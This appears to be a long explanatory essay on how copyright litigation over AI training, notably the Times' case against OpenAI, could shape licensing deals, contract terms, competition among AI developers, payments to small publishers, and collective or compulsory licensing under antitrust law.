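A publisher that loses in court can still refuse access, but only if it can keep crawlers out. Suppose the developer in the example can get $12 million of the $15 million in value by fetching articles without permission, through a disguised crawler or copies on other sites. A licence would then add only $3 million in value, so the developer would pay no more than that. Better technical barriers would let the publisher charge its earlier price again, even if copyright law stayed the same.

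In one case, blocking may have led Anthropic to buy election data from the Associated Press. Large developers also have reputations and investors to consider, which may make them less willing than an obscure start-up to disguise their crawlers.

Blocking hurts some publishers much more than others. Judging by the Copilot figures, the Times would probably lose few visits by leaving a chatbot's answers. Kelly says small publishers mostly want people to discover them, and they may value even a few visits. Blocking also does more harm if a company uses one crawler for both its search engine and its AI answers, because a publisher that blocks that crawler could disappear from ordinary search results.

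Some publishers may prefer visibility to cash. Kelly points to Yelp, the local reviews company, whose agreement with OpenAI lets a user who asks ChatGPT for a plumber request a quote through Yelp. He expects the Times to reach a similar agreement to sell subscriptions, games and recipes inside the answers. Suppose such a feature brought the publisher in the example $4 million in new subscriptions. Its net cost of giving access would fall from $5 million to $1 million, and an even split would lower the cash price from $10 million to $8 million. But the publisher's gain from the deal would rise from $5 million to $7 million, so a lower licence fee doesn't always mean that a publisher has lost bargaining power.

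### Writing the uncertainty into contracts

Walter advises lawyers who draft AI contracts to separate provenance risk from use risk now, without waiting for Judge Stein or Congress. Provenance risk is the danger that someone obtained the material unlawfully, and use risk is the danger that training on it or displaying it is unlawful. Anthropic won on fair use but still owed money for piracy, and a developer that buys every article legitimately can still lose on fair use.

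He first applies the distinction to the questions a customer should ask an AI supplier before signing. Besides asking whether the supplier licensed its training data, the customer should ask where the data came from, whether the supplier can trace it, and whether any of the collection resembled Anthropic's bulk downloading. The contract should contain separate warranties, or promises that certain facts are true, for provenance and use. Its indemnities, in which one side agrees to cover the other's losses, should allow for a ruling that reduces one risk and leaves the other. For example, a win for OpenAI on training could leave a supplier with little risk in giving a use indemnity but wouldn't make a provenance indemnity any safer.

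The same separation would help a publisher that sells licences. It can reasonably promise that it owns the articles its staff wrote, but it may not own agency copy, photographs or freelance work, so it should leave those out or check the rights first. It has much less reason to promise that every use the developer makes of the articles will be lawful. Revera also recommends stating expressly whether a licence permits training, because otherwise the two sides would have to argue about it after the ruling.

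Publishers could further protect their income with a change-in-law clause, which sets out what happens if a court or legislature changes the rules during the contract. Suppose a developer pays $12 million a year, including $4 million for training. The clause could end the training fee if training becomes lawful without a licence and keep the other $8 million in place. If the contract had one combined price and let the developer cancel after a favourable ruling, the publisher could lose all $12 million or have to renegotiate under that threat. The clause should also specify which ruling counts, because Judge Stein's decision could come long before any appeal ends. A publisher might also ask for a higher fee if the courts decide that training needs permission.

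Published accounts of the news deals mention no clause of this kind, though most of the contracts are secret. Without one, a buyer generally can't stop paying just because it no longer needs everything it bought. In a multi-year agreement such as Condé Nast's with Meta, which Davies reported on 30 November, the agreed price would then apply until the agreement ended, and a ruling would affect the publisher when it tried to renew.

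## Would required licensing favour the largest AI developers and publishers?

In the passage that Techdirt quotes, the Justice Department made two independent claims about competition. It warned that smaller developers might be unable to afford licences, which would leave the field to the biggest firms, and that the fees would "disproportionately benefit legacy media outlets" because those outlets have published so much.

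A ruling for the Times would not set a fee. Whether the department's fears came true would depend a good deal on how developers then bought licences, which they could do one at a time, from a collective, or at a rate set by the government.

### Could only the richest developers pay?

Vivek Shah of Ziff Davis replied that computing is the real barrier to entry. He wrote that only a handful of companies can raise enough money to build a leading model, which is why startups build on those models instead of competing with them. He compared the $750 billion OpenAI expects to spend on computing by 2030 with American music royalties of under $20 billion a year, and said a similar payment to news publishers would be "a rounding error".

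Shah compared one year of royalties with several years of computing. Quartz (2026) reported in July that the $750 billion runs through 2030, but gave no start date. Stan (2026) reported that a company presentation from the same month put computing and infrastructure at about $856 billion for 2026 to 2030. Shah's figure therefore probably also covers five years, although the two totals may not include the same things. Over five years, $750 billion averages $150 billion a year. The $20 billion in royalties would be 13 per cent of that, or 12 per cent of the yearly average using the higher total. It would also be more than half of the roughly $36 billion in revenue that the presentation gave for 2026.

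Shah's conclusion about the largest developers holds up, though his comparison exaggerates it. A bill of $20 billion a year would be more than a rounding error if OpenAI paid it alone. But OpenAI would share the bill with other developers, and if it paid a quarter, its $5 billion would be about 3 per cent of its average computing budget. Shah also took the $20 billion figure from another industry. By Public Knowledge's count, AI companies have so far committed $3 billion to news publishers, which is equal to 0.4 per cent of OpenAI's planned computing spending.

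The department worried that smaller developers could not pay for licences, though it never doubted that the largest could. Shah's better argument is that a company that can't afford licences can't afford the computers either. This is probably right for leading models. *The economics of copyright and AI* (Peukert, 2025), a study for the European Parliament, cites estimates from 2024 that training a top model costs more than tens of millions of dollars, with hardware and energy making up roughly half to 70 per cent of the cost and staff the rest. If costs kept growing at the same rate, the most expensive training runs would pass $1 billion by 2027.

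But many developers build smaller or more specialised models, and for them, whether the fee is flat or a share of revenue matters as much as its size. Suppose a news archive costs a flat $10 million. That is less than a hundredth of 1 per cent of OpenAI's average annual computing budget, but it would double the costs of a developer with a $10 million budget. If the price were instead 2 per cent of revenue, a startup with $5 million in sales would pay $100,000.

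Private deals are closer to the flat fee. Peukert (2025) points out in *Content Licensing Agreements Will Concentrate Markets Without Standardized Access* that any developer that wants a large archive needs people to negotiate the contract, audit the use and integrate the files. Large buyers may also get volume discounts, early access or exclusive rights. He and the department agree on this point.

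Abbott and Marar (2026) argue in *Is Data Really a Barrier to Entry?* that data is not currently a barrier in generative AI, because developers can get it from open-source collections or buy it in a thriving market. But developers can still train on much of the open web without paying, so the argument is stronger evidence about the present than about what would happen after a ruling that they must pay.

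Masnick's fear that such a ruling would leave only the biggest companies is most plausible for open-weight developers. They let anyone download their models, so they earn nothing from most copies and can't see how often people use them. They would have to absorb a flat fee, and they couldn't calculate a royalty per answer. A company that sells access to its model, by contrast, can count the answers and pass a fee on to its customers.

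Startups that adapt open models would then be affected indirectly. Adapting a model takes comparatively little data, and Peukert cites a study of 310 adapted models, most of which outperformed GPT-4 on a wide range of tasks. But these startups depend on someone else to train and release the original model. Masnick still overstates the effect when he says that fees would eliminate the alternatives, because some developers of open-weight models are rich. Meta, which released its Llama models for download, could afford to license text if it thought giving a model away was worth the cost.

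### Would publishers enforce licences against small developers?

Large developers may benefit from paying for licences. Two law professors, Lemley and Noti-Victor, argued in November 2025 that companies such as OpenAI and Amazon could be buying licences they don't need partly because the purchases hurt smaller rivals. Each deal helps show that a market for training licences exists, which makes a court more likely to count lost fees as harm. OpenAI trained its early models without paying, but a newcomer facing an established market would have to pay from the start.

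They call this "anticompetitive acquiescence" and cite music streaming as a precedent. For almost a decade, the established services did not object to paying royalties that arguably duplicated others, and Congress then made the payments compulsory for everyone. The professors admit that motive is hard to prove, since a developer may just want to avoid a lawsuit. Lemley also discloses that he represents Anthropic and Stability AI, which would benefit if judges took his advice to give such deals little weight.

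*Fears of Anticompetitive Acquiescence in AI Copyright Do Not Survive Empiricism* (Jing, 2026) replies that a precedent costs a startup nothing unless somebody sues it and collects. A copyright case about training costs roughly as much to bring against a four-person company as against a giant, but the small company would go bankrupt before it paid a large award. Jing, who investigated the AI industry at the Federal Trade Commission, finds that publishers and other copyright owners have almost exclusively sued rich companies. She compares this with patent litigation, where research found that a large increase in a company's cash (one standard deviation) roughly doubled its odds of being sued by a firm that owns patents but makes no products.

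If Jing is right, a duty to license would burden OpenAI more than its small rivals, the opposite of what the department predicted. Her argument works best for companies that stay small, because a startup that succeeds becomes worth suing, and investors know this when they decide how much to invest. Jing accepts that the risk could deter investors but expects the effect to be modest, because they also know which companies publishers tend to sue. That may not reassure a startup whose customers want a promise that its training data is lawful.

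She makes an exception for collective licensing. An organisation that represents thousands of owners could send the same demand to hundreds of startups at little cost, which might make small developers worth pursuing. Collective licensing is the scheme most likely to help small publishers, but it could expose small developers to claims they now escape. Jing worries more about exclusive deals, which could shut rivals out of an archive whatever the courts decide about fair use.

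### How much of the money reaches small publishers?

Journalism researcher Courtney Radsch describes three tiers of sellers in Brookings' *Same gatekeepers, new tollbooths in the AI content licensing market* (2026). Well-known national and international publishers negotiate directly with AI companies. Others use marketplaces and payment services. Local newspapers, regional broadcasters and ethnic media are "effectively absent" from licensing. Her account comes from a longer report that drew on more than 35 interviews and consultations, according to Open Markets Institute's *Landmark New Report Warns That A Flawed AI Content Market is Accelerating*.

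Even the marketplaces have been selective. Digiday reported that Microsoft had opened its marketplace to only a small group of publishers, and that executives at a few other publishers had written to Microsoft and received no reply.

Nobody appears to have published a breakdown of AI payments by size of publisher, but News Corp's reported contracts with OpenAI and Meta give a rough idea. Together they could be worth about $400 million over their minimum terms, more than an eighth of the $3 billion that AI companies have committed to news publishers. Both figures are uncertain, but that is still a large share for one company.

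But this pattern is evidence of who gets paid when the law doesn't require licensing. A requirement would at least give a small newspaper a claim to payment. If training is free, that newspaper gets nothing for the use of its work, so the department's argument is more about the gap between large and small publishers than about small publishers' income.

The department also attributed the gap to the volume of text that established publishers own. Volume would favour them, but the subsidy need not be large. If developers paid $20 billion a year for everything in a training set of 15 trillion tokens, the size of the one Meta used for Llama 3, and divided the money evenly by length, a 500-word article (about 670 tokens) would earn 89 cents a year. If the Times's 6 million articles in the lawsuit averaged that length, they would earn about $5.4 million a year, roughly a quarter of what Amazon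 reportedly pays the newspaper now. A weekly that had printed 20 such articles an issue for 50 years would earn about $46,000 a year.

The Times would get more than 100 times as much as the weekly, but the weekly might be able to hire a reporter with its share. The example favours small papers because it assumes an enormous pool and that the training data includes a complete archive, but it shows that the department's "large subsidies" depend on how a scheme divides the money. Established publishers would do much better if only news organisations shared the pool, or if developers paid more for professional writing than for the rest of the web.

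### What local newsrooms could lose

In *Local News Could Lose in The New York Times vs. OpenAI Case* (2026), Spence Purnell of the R Street Institute, a think tank that favours free markets, argues that a rule that suits the Times won't necessarily save a small local weekly. Citing figures from Northwestern University, he writes that 212 American counties have no local news source and another 1,525 have only one. About one in seven Americans has limited or no access to local news. The Times has nearly 13 million subscribers and competes with local papers for the one news subscription that most people will ever buy.

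Purnell adds that local newsrooms could lose tools they already use. A $10 million programme at the Lenfest Institute, which supports local journalism, pays for AI specialists to build tools for reporting and for finding readers and revenue. Other grants have paid for software that searches public records and for chatbots that answer readers' questions from a newspaper's archive. He thinks required licensing would make such tools more expensive and less capable, and that destroying OpenAI's models would disable systems newsrooms rely on.

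Peukert's study supports part of this, because he finds that users of AI products, not developers, would bear most of the cost of copyright royalties. But the sums may be small. A two-person newsroom that spends $600 a year on AI tools would pay another $78 if the price rose by 13 per cent. Losing a model altogether would be far worse, but a judge would not automatically order its withdrawal, and developers could avoid such an order by paying.

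The county figures are a good measure of how weak local news has become, but they provide little evidence about licensing. Local papers were closing long before ChatGPT existed, and it isn't clear that either free training or modest licence fees would bring them back. The local publishers who filed an amicus brief for the plaintiffs evidently judged the risks differently from Purnell.

The department thought that language models help independent publishers, partly because an author with little money could generate an illustration instead of paying a photographer. That saves a small publisher money at the expense of someone who may be no richer. The department also thought that chatbots can direct readers to dissenting sources. Peukert cites evidence of a similar effect from an older technology, as visits to local news sites rose after Google News introduced a local feature. But Radsch reports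 that click-through rates from AI systems had fallen sixfold by the end of 2025, so a chatbot can name an obscure newspaper without sending it many readers.

### Collective and compulsory licences

Shah would pay small publishers through a system modelled on ASCAP and BMI, which sell blanket licences for music. A radio station pays each society and can then play any song in that society's catalogue. The society collects data on what stations play and divides the money among songwriters and music publishers, so a songwriter with one modest hit doesn't have to negotiate with thousands of stations.

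Sag (2025), in *The False Hope of Content Licensing at Internet Scale*, doubts that collective licensing would work for training. The Times would need about 316,000 years to write the 15 trillion tokens used for Llama 3, so licences from big publishers could never supply enough text. A collecting society would have to represent almost everyone who has written anything online. Unlike ASCAP, which knows which songs people play, it would also have no reliable way to tell which works influenced an answer.

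Sag argues that without a measure of use, the society could only divide its money equally among everyone with a claim, and most shares would be too small to send. ASCAP doesn't make direct deposits below $1 or write cheques below $100. In the example above, someone with a single 500-word blog post would be owed less than $1. Sag expects that only large owners, who already have deals, would receive any money.

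A licence for news alone would be easier to run, because a society could pay publishers by some measure other than influence, such as the number of articles or journalists. Retrieval would be easier still to license, because the system can record which page it fetched, so the society could divide the fees much as ASCAP divides performance fees.

Publishers are only beginning to build a collective licensing system. The collective run by Really Simple Licensing had about 1,500 media members when the Reuters Institute wrote about it in 2026, but its licence for AI companies was not yet active. It plans to offer all its members' content for a single price, while letting publishers withdraw specific material or opt out of individual deals.

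A compulsory licence would go further. Peukert proposes that a public authority set the fee and let any qualified developer who pays it train on copyrighted web material. Larger companies would pay more in total, and smaller creators would receive money through existing collecting societies. García also recommends compulsory licences, to keep AI startups in the market. A compulsory licence would meet both of the department's objections if the authority chose the rates well, but publishers would lose the right to refuse permission.

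In his study for the European Parliament, Peukert used an economic model to compare this system with private licensing, free training, and free training with an opt-out. Compulsory licensing gave the greatest total benefit under most of the assumptions he tried. Private licensing had high negotiating costs and patchy coverage, and free training gave creators too little reason to keep producing. The opt-out came last because it reduced the supply of text without paying anyone. Peukert belongs to two German collecting societies, and his results depend on assumptions about costs and incentives that nobody has measured well. The Parliament itself asked for voluntary collective licensing in March 2026, according to Wolters Kluwer's *Collective Licensing for Gen AI Training*.

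Peukert supports paying creators in order to encourage new work, not to reward old work for its own sake. That reasoning favours a local paper that still covers council meetings over the owner of a large archive. It gives little support to the Times's claim for fees on articles from before 1981.

But payment may not protect a publisher's readership. *Paying Creators for Training Data Can Increase AI Displacement* (Luo, Manzoor and colleagues, 2026) models a platform that sells work by two creators, one better than the other, alongside AI-generated work trained on both. Without payment for training data, the weaker creator earns only a share of her sales revenue. If that falls below her cost of staying, she leaves and the platform loses her work as training data. The platform therefore keeps the price of creators' work low enough to preserve her sales.

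With compensation, the weaker creator also receives half of the share α of the revenue from AI-generated work. That can cover her costs even if *D* is zero, so the platform raises the price of creators' work and her customers switch to AI. Both creators end up with more money, but the weaker one sells nothing to the public. Consumers are worse off, although the AI is no better and no cheaper.

The model fits a stock-photo site better than journalism, because OpenAI doesn't set the price of a newspaper subscription. But Luo and colleagues' tests of different ways to divide the money are relevant to small publishers. An equal split kept the weaker creator on the platform even when her work contributed little to the AI, while a split based on contribution sometimes failed to keep her. A news licence that pays strictly by usefulness to an AI model could likewise leave out small papers whose reporting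 few users ask about.

### Antitrust limits on joint bargaining

Publishers can't simply form a group and set a common price. The Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, prohibits agreements among competitors that unreasonably restrain trade, and courts normally treat price-fixing as illegal without asking whether the price was fair. An agreement among publishers to block a developer's crawlers until the developer paid them all could also count as an unlawful boycott. Each publisher may block a crawler on its own, and publishers may generally share a technical format for licence terms, as long as they don't use it to coordinate prices.

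ASCAP and BMI show how a collective can operate within these limits. In *BMI v. CBS* (1979), the Supreme Court held that a blanket licence was not automatically illegal price-fixing, because it offered buyers something no individual songwriter could sell. Courts must instead weigh the licence's benefits against its harm to competition. Both societies have operated since 1941 under court-approved settlements with the Justice Department. These require them to leave members free to license songs directly, to license any station that asks, and not to discriminate between similar buyers. If a society and a buyer can't agree on a fee, a federal judge in New York sets one.

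The department therefore has more than 80 years of experience with a licensing system that small buyers can use. Similar rules for news would largely address its fear that only the largest developers could get licences, though they wouldn't guarantee a low price. A news collective that offered a single licence while leaving its members free to make their own deals would have a reasonable defence under *BMI*. It would still face legal risk without a settlement to protect it or a protective law of the kind the White House has suggested.

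Congress has considered such protection before. The Journalism Competition and Preservation Act, which never became law, would have let news publishers bargain jointly with the largest online platforms. The version that a Senate committee approved in 2022 excluded newspapers with 1,500 or more full-time employees, so the biggest publishers could not have dominated the group.

Joint bargaining also needs a buyer who will negotiate. Almost the whole Danish news industry bargains through the group that sued OpenAI in February 2026. The Reuters Institute reports that OpenAI would not pay the group for training on its members' articles. The Open Markets Institute says collective bargaining has been effective in Canada and Australia, but the Canadian result was mixed. Google agreed to pay 100 million Canadian dollars a year, most of it divided according to how many journalists each outlet employs.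 Meta paid nothing and removed news from Facebook and Instagram in Canada.
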